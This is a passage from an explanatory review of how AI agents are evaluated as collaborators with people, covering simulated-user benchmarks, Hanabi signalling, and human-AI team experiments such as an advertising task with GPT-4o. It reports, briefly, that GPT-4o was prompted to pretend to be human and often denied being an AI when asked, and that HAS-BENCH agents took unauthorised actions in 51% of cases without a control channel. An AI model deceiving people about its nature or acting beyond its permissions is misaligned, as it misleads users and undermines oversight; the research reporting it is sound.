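The researchers then trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, by letting it play with the varied partners. It earned one reward for the result of the game and others at each step for valid output, for communicating and for its manner towards the partner, as rated by a language model. These are the results in the two positions:

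| Game and position | Before training | After training | GPT-5.2, not trained for the games |
|---|---|---|---|
| Household steps, first player | 84.5 | 71.6 | 67.5 |
| Household steps, second player | 90.0 | 63.7 | 63.0 |
| Cooking score, first player | 86.9 | 99.2 | 135.2 |
| Cooking score, second player | 85.9 | 102.4 | 137.1 |

The four improvements average 19.5%. Training also raised the ratings for helpfulness, trustfulness and empathy by an average of 24.4%. That average includes a 63% rise in helpfulness for the first player in the cooking game, from 0.45 to 0.74. This percentage is large mostly because the starting rating was very low, given that GPT-5.2 received 1.63 on the same measure.

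These gains were also measured with partners much like those in training. The researchers made the training profiles for the household game by slightly altering the test profiles, and they trained on all five kitchens later used to measure the cooking score. In the tests, DeepSeek-V3.1 both played the partner and judged the agent's manner, so an agent that learned to suit this particular model would do well on both measures.

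CollabBench shows a danger of training by ordinary self-play. When the researchers removed the partners' profiles during training, the small model still became more efficient, but it gradually stopped communicating and played almost as if it were alone. The same happened when they kept the profiles but rewarded only the result of the game.

Fifteen people, with a mean age of about 22, then played one of three household tasks with the original model, the fully trained model and a version trained without the rewards for manner. Both trained versions needed significantly fewer steps than the original. People rated the fully trained model much higher on all three qualities and described the other trained version as efficient but cold. The benefits of training carried over from simulated partners to real ones, at least for one small model and these players. The study doesn't show whether the simulated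 partners behaved like the 15 people. It also had no human-human pairs, so it can't measure how far pairs of a person and an agent lag behind them.

### Changing how much the simulated person takes part

Prompts can also control how far a simulated person intervenes. Wu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *HAS-BENCH*, define five levels of human participation and test three of them on tasks adapted from existing benchmarks. There are 397 tasks, covering customer service, programming, research and bargaining. GPT-4.1 plays the person. The table shows the percentage of programming and research tasks completed when GPT-4.1 was also the agent:

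| Level | Division of work | Programming | Research |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | The agent works alone | 39.1 | 13.3 |
| A2 | The agent asks for input at key points | not tested | not tested |
| A3 | Both work as equals, going back and forth | 52.2 | 66.7 |
| A4 | The person leads and the agent assists | 63.5 | 70.0 |
| A5 | The person is involved throughout | not tested | not tested |

Within a level, researchers can switch three channels on or off: clarification, where the person supplies missing information; feedback, where the person corrects work in progress; and control, where the person can approve, stop or take over an action. On tasks where some actions needed permission, the agent avoided unauthorised actions in every case when it had only the control channel, but in 51% of cases when it had only the clarification channel.

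More participation did not always help. When moving from A3 to A4, the pair completed 27 programming and research tasks it had previously failed, but failed 13 it had previously completed. The new failures came from premature, redundant or distracting interventions. In this test, the simulated person at A4 sent prepared information at a fixed point in the conversation. Real people decide when to speak by watching what the agent does, so they might avoid some of these interruptions and make others.

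The completion rate was 8.4 points higher at A3 than at A1, averaged over all six domains and five agent models. GPT-4.1 gained 16.9 points and GPT-4.1 mini 13.7, while DeepSeek V3 gained only about 2.5 and Llama 3.1 8B gained nothing. The two models that gained most belong to the same family as the model that simulated the person. They may have been better at using help, but the simulated person's messages may also have been easier for them to interpret because the writing resembled their own. Wu and colleagues used other models to simulate the person on some of the tasks, but that can only show whether different simulated people produce similar results.

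The simulated person's style mattered most in bargaining, where success rates differed by 63 points between the easiest and hardest of three characters. In the customer-service domains, they differed by less than 7 points. A benchmark with only one character would miss these differences, but three invented characters don't show how common each style is among real people.

### Failures that literal hints would predict

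Success rates with a proxy don't show whether partners read each other's signals the way people do. Fukushima and colleagues' convention gap measures part of this in Hanabi, a card game where players can't see their own cards. The 50 cards come in five colours, numbered 1 to 5, and the players work together to build a stack of each colour in ascending order. A hint names a colour or a number and points to all the matching cards in the partner's hand. If someone plays a card that doesn't fit a stack, the pair loses a life, and losing three ends the game.

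Experienced players read more into a hint than its literal content. "This card is red" may also mean "play it now", since otherwise the partner would have had no reason to mention it. To detect such extra information, Fukushima and colleagues calculate how often the played cards should fail if hints meant only what they said:

convention gap = (1/N) × Σ p̂ᵢ − (1/N) × Σ yᵢ

N is the number of cards played. For each card, p̂ᵢ is the chance of failure calculated from the literal hints and the visible cards, and yᵢ is 1 if the card failed and 0 if it didn't. The gap is the predicted failure rate minus the observed one.

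Suppose hints have established that a card is red or blue and has a number from 2 to 5. The red stack has reached 1 and the blue stack 3, so only a red 2 or a blue 4 would fit. The player counts the copies that are not already visible, assuming that the hints say nothing about the other cards in the hand:

| Possible card | Unseen copies | Fits a stack |
|---|---|---|
| Red 2 | 1 | yes |
| Red 3 | 1 | no |
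| Red 4 | 1 | no |
| Red 5 | 1 | no |
| Blue 2 | 1 | no |
| Blue 3 | 0 | no |
| Blue 4 | 2 | yes |
| Blue 5 | 1 | no |

Of the eight unseen copies, three would fit and five would fail, so the predicted chance of failure is 62.5%. If players in such positions failed only 10% of the time, the convention gap would be 52.5 percentage points.

Over many games, the gap is zero if the cards are shuffled fairly, the partner's choices reveal nothing beyond their literal content, and the player uses only what the game has shown. If the shuffle is fair and the player has no outside information, a nonzero gap means that the partner's choices revealed something more. The pair need not have agreed on a convention, because a partner who tends to point at playable cards also creates a positive gap.

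A gap of zero is harder to interpret. A player who plays only cards that are certain to fit always has a gap of zero, however much the partner's hints reveal. That explains much of the result for AI pairs:

| Who played the cards | Predicted failure | Observed failure | Convention gap | Plays certain to succeed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People with human partners | 31.4% | 5.3% | +26.2 points | 42% |
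| People with AI partners | 39.1% | 22.7% | +16.4 points | 35% |
| AI agents with AI partners | 8.0% | 8.6% | −0.6 points | 82% |

All the agents behind this table follow handwritten rules, and none is a language model. Ordinary players would probably have a smaller gap than these human pairs, who had a published system of signals.

The comparison of three AI partners is the most useful part for judging an agent. People took similar risks with all three, with a predicted failure rate of 38% to 41%. They actually failed 14.4% of the time with Full and 17.6% with Intentional, two agents that choose hints to get the person to take a particular action. With Outer, which chooses hints only to supply missing information, people failed 34.4% of the time. A test of only the hints' literal content would have missed most of this difference.

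Reading too much into a partner's behaviour can also do harm. When people in human pairs played cards that no hint had pointed to, 22% of those plays failed, compared with a predicted 68%. With AI partners, 84% failed, compared with a predicted 72%. The players may have assumed that the agent's silence or timing meant something when it didn't.

Two programs can also develop their own signals. Fukushima and colleagues tested agents trained by Off-Belief Learning, a method that doesn't use language models. Agents at the first level interpret past actions almost literally, and those at each higher level interpret them as the choices of an agent one level below. When the agents played with copies of themselves, the gap rose from 1.6 points at the first level to 21.7 at the fifth. A large gap between copies therefore shows that they exchange more than literal information, but a person might not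 understand their signals.

The LLM results come from a separate experiment in an appendix. GPT-5.4, GPT-5.4 mini and Qwen3.6-A3B played with a new version of Full. GPT-5.4 mini and Qwen3.6-A3B were each tested with and without written reasoning, and each of the five setups played 50 games of up to 30 rounds. Full's plays had a gap of 11.8 to 37.8 points, so Full got more information from the models' hints than their literal content. The gap on GPT-5.4's plays was only 1.3 points, but 96% of those plays were certain to succeed. We can't tell whether it understood Full's hints, because it almost never relied on one to make an uncertain play. GPT-5.4 mini without written reasoning made more uncertain plays. It failed on 77% of these 56 plays, close to the 72% predicted from the literal content of the hints. No people took part, so we don't know whether a person would find these models overly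 cautious.

### Simulated and real people on the same tasks

To learn how well a proxy stands in for people, researchers have to test both on the same task with the same agent. *Human vs. Agent in Task-Oriented Conversations* (2025) notes that such direct comparisons were still scarce. Zhou et al. and Seshadri et al. have since made them using τ-bench, a set of customer-service tasks in which the customer knows what they want and the agent can search and change the company's records. The partners are less equal than in a placement or tangram game, but they still have to exchange private information to succeed.

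Zhou and colleagues had 451 people act as customers in 165 retail and airline tasks, with GPT-5.2 as the agent. The agent succeeded in 63.6% of these conversations. It did better with most of the general-purpose models that played the customer, succeeding up to 77.8% of the time. It did worse with four models that other researchers had trained to imitate users or human conversation, but Zhou and colleagues attribute this to those models' difficulty following complicated instructions.

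GPT-4o illustrates how the simulated customers differed:

| Share of the customer's turns | People | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Short | 29.0% | 1.0% |
| Polite | 15.3% | 49.0% |
| Expressing uncertainty | 7.3% | 14.6% |
| Changing approach | 8.4% | 19.1% |

A typical simulated customer opened with a full name, an email address and an order number, while a real customer was more likely to ask for help with a return and wait for questions. Real customers also complained when the agent got things wrong, whereas simulated ones tended to try another approach politely. The simulated customers' habits remove much of what makes the agent's job difficult.

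The people were following a script too, and some may have forgotten part of it. A conversation counts as successful only if the final records exactly match the expected ones, so a forgotten request would count against the agent. People judged the agent successful in 71% of the conversations that the benchmark marked as failures. They also judged a third of the conversations it marked as successes to be failures or only partial successes. The 14-point difference in benchmark score between people and the most favourable simulator therefore may not reflect a difference in how many customers got what they wanted.

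Having a simulated customer rate the agent doesn't solve this problem. GPT-5.1 gave the agent higher ratings than people did for human-likeness and willingness to use it again, but was slightly stricter in judging whether the task was complete. A better model isn't reliably a better stand-in either. Zhou and colleagues combined similarity in behaviour, results and ratings into a score out of 100. Groups of people scored 92.7 when compared with one another, while the best simulator, DeepSeek V3.1, scored 76.0. Telling GPT-5 mini how people differ from simulators made some of its habits more like people's, but lowered its overall score from 70.9 to 64.6 on a set of 50 tasks.

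Seshadri and colleagues show that an accurate average can hide large errors. They ran retail tasks five times each, with GPT-4o as both agent and customer, then chose three tasks at each of the six possible success rates, from 0% to 100%, so the simulated average was 50%. With American participants as customers, the same agent succeeded 45.2% of the time, about 5 points less. But within each group of three tasks, the success rate with people differed from the simulated rate by 15.1 points on average. The agent succeeded with people in 30.8% of conversations on tasks that had always failed in simulation, and in 39.0% on tasks with a simulated rate of 60%.

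Chance may explain part of the result for the hardest tasks. A task with a true simulated success rate of 20% would fail five times in a row about a third of the time, so some of these tasks were probably easier than they looked. Chance is a weaker explanation for the drop from 60% to 39%. GPT-4o averaged 68% across all retail tasks, so if those tasks had been selected partly by luck, their success rate should have risen toward that average in a new run.

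The error also depended on who the customer was. The agent succeeded in 50.6% of conversations with speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% with speakers of African American Vernacular English. The simulated average of 50% was within one point of the first group's rate but over 10 points too high for the second. With the same agent, the success rate on the full set of retail tasks was 67.0% when Claude Sonnet 3.7 played the customer and 75.9% when Claude Sonnet 4.5 did.

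Chang and colleagues' study of household chores offers a similar comparison in a physical task. The faster Llama model's advantage became obvious only with real people, who didn't wait for the robot.

### What a substitute can establish

Tests with copies or simulated people work well for finding faults that don't depend on the partner. If an agent forgets which rooms it has visited or breaks a promise to a copy of itself, researchers can study the fault without recruiting anyone, then replay the same situation with a corrected agent. A human partner might compensate for the original fault, but would have to do extra work.

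Proxies can also help to choose between versions of an agent, provided the versions don't differ mainly in a way that doesn't affect the proxy. For example, tests won't show the benefit of faster replies if the simulated partner always waits, or the benefit of good questions if it explains everything at the start. Testing with several proxies helps to rule out results that depend on one model or prompt, but not results that depend on a trait all the proxies share, such as excessive politeness.

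No proxy for human partners can measure the performance gap, because calculating it requires the mean score of people working with the agent. If simulated partners raised an agent's score by 14 points, as in the most favourable case on τ-bench, a true 14-point gap could look like no gap.

Zhou and colleagues recommend using simulators for broad comparisons, then having people do a smaller set of tasks that includes easy and hard ones from every domain. Researchers would report whether the agents still ranked in the same order. This check can be much smaller than the simulation, but it would still need about 330 human conversations per agent to have an 80% chance of distinguishing an agent that succeeds 75% of the time from one that succeeds 65% of the time. With 50 per agent, researchers could reliably detect only a difference of about 25 percentage points.

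## How people behave with an AI partner, and whether the gap appears in workplace tasks

People who think their partner is a program may write, ask questions and trust it differently even before it makes a mistake. The joint score then depends on the person's expectations as well as the partner's ability. Most experiments with LLM partners can't separate these two effects, because most participants realise they are playing with a model.

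### Telling people different things about the same partner

Let S(partner, belief) be the mean score of people who have a certain kind of partner and a certain belief about it. The gap between people who know they have a human partner and people who know they have an AI partner then splits into two parts:

S(human, human) − S(AI, AI) = [S(human, human) − S(human, AI)] + [S(human, AI) − S(AI, AI)]

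The first bracket is the effect of what people believe about their partner, since the partner is a person in both terms and only the belief changes. The second is the effect of the partner's behaviour when everyone believes they are working with an AI. Measuring either effect requires an unusual team in which people believe their human partner is an AI.

It is easier to keep a program as the partner and vary what people know. Corti and Gillespie (2016), in *Co-constructing intersubjectivity with artificial conversational agents*, had people talk with Cleverbot, a chatbot from before the era of LLMs. Some knew that a chatbot was producing the replies and others did not. Some read the replies on a screen, while others sat opposite a person who heard them through an earpiece and spoke them aloud. People made fewer attempts to repair misunderstandings if they knew about the chatbot, and also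 if they used the screen. (LSE's *Altercations with A.I. or correcting a chat bot*, a news item about the study, describes the human body as making no difference, but the paper reports that it did.)

In a tangram or placement game, a pair loses points when nobody repairs a misunderstanding, so this habit could lower a mixed pair's score. But Cleverbot's replies were often strange, and people who knew the replies came from a bot may have reasonably concluded that correcting it was pointless. The experiment had no joint score, so it didn't measure how the missing repairs affected performance.

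The tangram game offers some evidence that people's beliefs about whether their partner is human explain only part of the gap. When Jones and colleagues gave GPT-5 a more humanlike prompt, far more of its partners took it for a person, but accuracy stayed well below that of human pairs. If those beliefs were the main cause, the new prompt should have closed much of the gap.

### A human expert posing as an AI

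In *Perception of an AI Teammate in an Embodied Control Task* (Qin, Lee and Sajda, 2025), teams of three steered a spacecraft through rings in virtual reality. Each member controlled one kind of movement and saw only part of the surroundings. Ten teams were made up entirely of ordinary participants. In the other 12, the third member was an experimenter who knew the task well and played "Alice", whom the researchers introduced as an advanced AI that could understand speech and talk.

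The teams with Alice passed significantly fewer rings than the all-human teams (p = 0.0001). Her teammates talked less than people in the all-human teams and moved their controls more often around each ring, although Alice moved hers about as often as a human third member did. The drop in conversation can't be the main reason for the lower score, because the teams with Alice did worse even in trials where the rules forbade talking. Over the three sessions, people came to rate Alice as more helpful and trustworthy, but their teams still scored lower than the all-human teams.

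The test statistic implies a difference of about two standard deviations, which is suspiciously large for an effect of the label alone. Qin and colleagues ran the two kinds of team in separate phases and did not randomly assign people to them. Alice was also an expert whom the researchers had trained to play consistently, while the third member of the all-human teams was a novice who learned alongside the others. Expertise should have helped, but consistency may have made Alice less responsive to her teammates. To isolate the label's effect, the same expert would have to play in every team and pose as an AI in only half of them.

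People also often cooperate less with a partner they know to be artificial, a pattern that *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines* (2026) calls the machine penalty. The penalty doesn't always appear. In a public goods game reported in *Bounded Normative Equivalence in Human-AI Cooperation* (2026), each player decided how much money to put into a shared pot. Three people played with a bot that gave everything, gave nothing or matched the group's previous average. Three of the game's six versions labelled the bot as a human, and the other three labelled it as an AI. People's cooperation depended on how the group behaved, not on the label.

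Players in that game saw only anonymous results for the whole group, so they had little opportunity to treat the bot differently. In a two-player task, every message and mistake comes from one identifiable partner. But a joint score removes any reason to exploit that partner, so a machine penalty could appear only as reduced effort or patience. These experiments don't measure how large that reduction would be.

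### Preferring a partner one can control

What people want from a partner can also differ from what raises the score. McDonald and Gonzalez (2025), in *Controllable Complementarity*, studied this in Overcooked with agents that learned by reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error, and were not LLMs. During training, each agent received an extra reward for certain jobs:

training reward = reward for the pair's deliveries + Σ (weight of a job × times the agent did that job)

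The weights changed from game to game and the agent could observe them, so it learned to adjust its behavior to them. A person could later set a job's weight to −1 (discourage), 0 (neutral) or +1 (encourage). Someone who wanted the agent to cook and leave the serving to them would encourage putting onions in the pot and discourage delivering dishes.

In the main experiment, 116 people each played in two of five kitchens. They played three rounds with an agent whose settings they chose before the round, three with an agent whose settings they could see but not change, and three with an agent whose settings were hidden. After each round they rated the agent on a 21-step scale. At equal scores, people rated the controllable agent 1.55 steps more effective and 1.39 steps more enjoyable than the one with hidden settings.

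People found an agent more predictable when they could see its settings, whether or not they had chosen them. When they chose the settings themselves, they also found the agent more effective and enjoyable, especially if it appeared to follow those settings. In every kitchen, people were most likely to pick the controllable agent as their partner for a tenth round.

In three of the five kitchens, people favoured settings that encouraged one job and discouraged the other, although different settings had scored as well or better. McDonald and Gonzalez interpret this as a preference for predictable partners. The players may also have found a clear division of labour easier to think about. In both cases, people could rate an obedient agent like the one in the placement game above a more independent one that would earn a higher joint score. The ratings compare partners at equal scores, so they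 don't show whether control improved the results.

### Making advertisements with GPT-4o

All these tasks are games, but Ju and Aral (2026), in *Collaborating with AI Agents*, compared human-human and human-AI pairs on a task much closer to office work. In October 2024, they recruited people through Prolific to make online ads for a think tank's annual report and randomly assigned each a human or an AI partner. The latest version of their analysis covers 1,258 human-AI teams and 493 human-human teams. They excluded 83 of the original 576 human-human teams because one partner did not finish, so these teams no longer involved two people working together.

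Both partners saw the same ad on the screen, with a headline, a main text, a description and an image. Either could change any part of it while they chatted. They could choose one of seven stock pictures or generate a new one with DALL-E 3. Each team had 40 minutes to submit as many ads as it could. A few $100 prizes depended on the number of ads, their quality and how well they later performed.

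The agent used OpenAI's August 2024 version of GPT-4o. Every ten seconds, the software sent the model the instructions, the current text, a screenshot of the image, the chat and a record of its own actions, and prompted it for its next action. The model could send a message, edit the text, select or generate an image, or wait. Only the person could submit an ad. The prompt also included instructions to make suggestions if the person went silent, to get agreement before acting and to pretend to be human. The agent was therefore proactive, unlike the one in the placement game.

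The table shows how the teams worked. Ju and Aral report some results only as differences and percentages, so the figures marked "about" are calculated from those.

| Measure | Human-human | Human-AI |
|---|---|---|
| Ads per team | 7.6 | 5.8 |
| Ads per person | 3.9 | 5.8 |
| Messages each person sent | about 22 | about 35 |
| Share of messages about the task | about 38% | about 47% |
| Share of social or emotional messages | about 56% | about 46% |
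| Text edits each person made | about 1,400 | about 380 |
| Share of text the partner wrote | 50% | 58% |

### More ads per person and fewer per team

Ju and Aral emphasise that people with an AI partner produced 50% more ads per worker than people in human pairs. The first row of the table shows that human-AI teams produced 24% fewer ads per team. Both figures are correct because the per-worker figure divides a human pair's output by two. A human-AI team is therefore ahead per worker whenever it produces more than half as many ads as a human pair.

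An employer who pays by the hour would care about output per person, but that figure doesn't show whether the AI helped because, as Ju and Aral acknowledge, nobody in the experiment worked alone. If one person could have made six ads alone in 40 minutes, GPT-4o added nothing to output. In human pairs, both members also had to confirm every submission.

Chang and colleagues' experiment with household chores shows that a count per person can be misleading. A person with the faster robot used 27% less human time than a human pair, when the steps of both people in the pair are added up. But a person working alone used even less, so the robot was a hindrance.

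### Text, images and clicks

Another 1,168 people rated the ads from 1 to 7. Human-AI teams' ads scored 0.32 points higher for text and 0.14 points lower for images than those of human pairs. The raters were equally likely to say they would click on either. Ju and Aral suggest that GPT-4o was good at writing but poor at judging which pictures would appeal to people, whereas two people could discuss the choice.

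Part of the advantage in text may come from filling in more of the form. Raters judged whether the text was "present, clear, relevant, and engaging", and people with an AI partner had completion rates 15 to 17 percentage points higher for the headline, the main text and the description. If an incomplete ad lost two points on average, a difference of 16 percentage points in completion would by itself produce the observed 0.32 points. Comparing only complete ads would show how much of the advantage came from better writing.

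Human-AI teams also wrote ads that were more alike than those of human pairs, especially when the person left more of the writing to GPT-4o. Ju and Aral measured this by converting each text into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then calculating its distance from the average of its group. The similarity would be a problem for a company that wants 20 different ideas to test, though it might not matter if the company wants only one good ad.

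In early 2025, the researchers ran about 2,000 of the ads on the social network X, where they appeared 4.9 million times and received 7,546 clicks. Ads by the two kinds of team did equally well in clicks, cost per click and time spent reading the report. The estimate for clicks is fairly precise, compatible with a range from about 6% fewer clicks for human-AI ads to 4% more.

Ju and Aral nevertheless conclude that human-AI collaboration raised the number of clicks through better text. They estimate a gain of roughly 1% by combining two results: human-AI ads scored 0.32 points higher for text, and each additional point went with about 3.5% more clicks. The link between text scores and clicks is a correlation, and ads with better text may have differed in other ways too. A gain of 1% is also well within the uncertainty of the overall comparison, which showed no difference. The safest reading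 is that GPT-4o was about as good a partner as a person for making ads that people click on, but that human-AI teams made fewer ads.

### Instructions instead of small talk

People wrote more to GPT-4o than to human partners, much as they wrote longer descriptions to GPT-5 in the tangram game. More of their messages to GPT-4o were about the task, such as asking for a picture of someone at a desk or telling the agent to handle the image while they wrote the headline. Human partners apologised for delays, reassured each other and negotiated over colours.

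In human pairs, people who sent a larger share of social and emotional messages produced more ads, while those who wrote mostly about the task produced fewer. Both associations almost vanished with an AI partner. A change from no task messages to only task messages was associated with 4.2 fewer ads in human pairs and 0.5 more in human-AI teams. These are correlations, and pairs that worked well together may have had more time and reason to chat.

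People also adjusted their trust as they worked. In the three minutes after someone first praised GPT-4o's work, its share of the writing was 6.6 percentage points higher than in the three minutes before. Praise in human pairs was not followed by such an increase. People can ask a program to do most of the work without seeming unfair, as they might with a colleague. People who delegated more submitted fewer ads, and their ads got better ratings for text but not for images.

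It is unclear how much of this behaviour came from people knowing that their partner was an AI. The researchers didn't reveal the partner's identity until afterwards, but GPT-4o confirmed that it was an AI in 37 of the 97 sessions in which the person asked. In the final survey, 94.5% of people paired with GPT-4o identified it as an AI, while 57.4% of those in human pairs identified their partner as a person. These figures exaggerate the difference, because Ju and Aral used a seven-point scale and counted the neutral midpoint as believing that the partner was an AI. Undecided people were therefore counted as correct if their partner was GPT-4o and incorrect if it was a person. Partners were still harder to identify in other experiments. In *The Social Blindspot in Human-AI Collaboration* (2025), people could not reliably distinguish undisclosed AI teammates from human ones, and they took human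 teammates for AI in 27.6% of cases.

People who recognised GPT-4o sent about 16 more messages than those who didn't, and a larger share of their messages were about the task. Longer conversations contain more clues about the partner, so people who sent more messages may have been more likely to identify it correctly. This would also explain why people in human pairs who correctly believed their partner was human sent about five more messages than those who didn't. Recognising GPT-4o might instead have made people more businesslike, but only 56 people failed to recognise it, which is too few to determine which explanation is right. Ju and Aral recommend a new experiment that tells some people what their partner is and leaves others uninformed.

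### Why the comparison comes out differently

If two partners can divide the work and add up what they produce, a simple model of the two kinds of team is

output of a human pair = 2h − c₁

output of a human-AI pair = h + m − c₂

where h is what one person would produce alone, m is what the model would produce alone, and c₁ and c₂ are the losses from coordinating. The performance gap is the difference between them:

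performance gap = (h − m) + (c₂ − c₁)

Suppose one person could make 6 ads alone, and two people working together lose 4 of their combined 12 to discussion, leaving 8. If a model could make 10 ads alone, it and a person could lose 7 of their combined 16 to poor coordination and still make 9. A human-AI pair can therefore produce more than a human pair despite coordinating worse, if the model is strong and its own work counts towards the result.

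In the tangram game, only the director knows the target and only the matcher can choose it. Every correct answer therefore depends on one partner understanding the other, and the model's other skills can't compensate for a misunderstanding. In the advertising task, both partners saw the same screen and had the same instructions. They could point to most things by editing them, and GPT-4o could write a whole ad even if it had misunderstood part of the conversation.

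| Task | Could one person do it alone? | What does only one partner know? | Result of human-AI pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tangrams and baskets | No | The target | Lower accuracy |
| Placement game | No | The layout of their own board | Lower score |
| Household chores | Yes | What they have found in the house | Similar completion, more steps |
| Advertisements | Yes | Nothing about the ad itself | Fewer ads, similar clicks |

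These tasks also differ in many other ways, including the model and what the agent could do, so four rows can't prove which feature matters. The larger body of research on people with and without AI help suggests something similar. Vaccaro and colleagues found that AI improved people's results more when it was better than them at the task, and when the two handled different parts of the work. Dividing the work was also associated with better results relative to whichever of the two did better alone. They describe these analyses as exploratory, and they made no comparisons with human pairs. They also found that crowdworkers, who do small online jobs for pay, benefited less from AI than other participants. Many experiments with AI partners recruit crowdworkers, so the results may understate what employees would achieve.

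Workplace experiments also show that adding AI to a team can help or hurt, depending on how the work is organised. In the Procter & Gamble experiment, individuals with AI matched two-person teams without it, and *Scaffolding Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) reports that teams with AI did best. That paper's own experiment, with 388 employees of the clothing company Gap Inc., tested a set procedure in which colleagues used AI as a shared tool. According to the summary in *We Ran a Research Sprint With AI* (2026), drafting with AI at the same time was associated with lower document quality, while encouraging people to treat AI as a thought partner brought gains mainly among the best documents. Neither experiment replaces a human colleague with an AI agent in otherwise identical teams, so neither can measure the performance gap.

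The advertising task could test whether split information creates a gap. In half of the teams, both partners would see everything, as before. In the other half, one partner would see the pictures and the other would know what the client wanted, so they would have to tell each other what they knew. Researchers would randomly assign human and AI partners in both halves, and a further group would work alone with all the information. If human-AI teams fell further behind human pairs only when the information was split, communication would be the cause, since the model's skill at writing ads would be the same in both halves. Comparing the teams with the people working alone would show whether either kind of partner helped.
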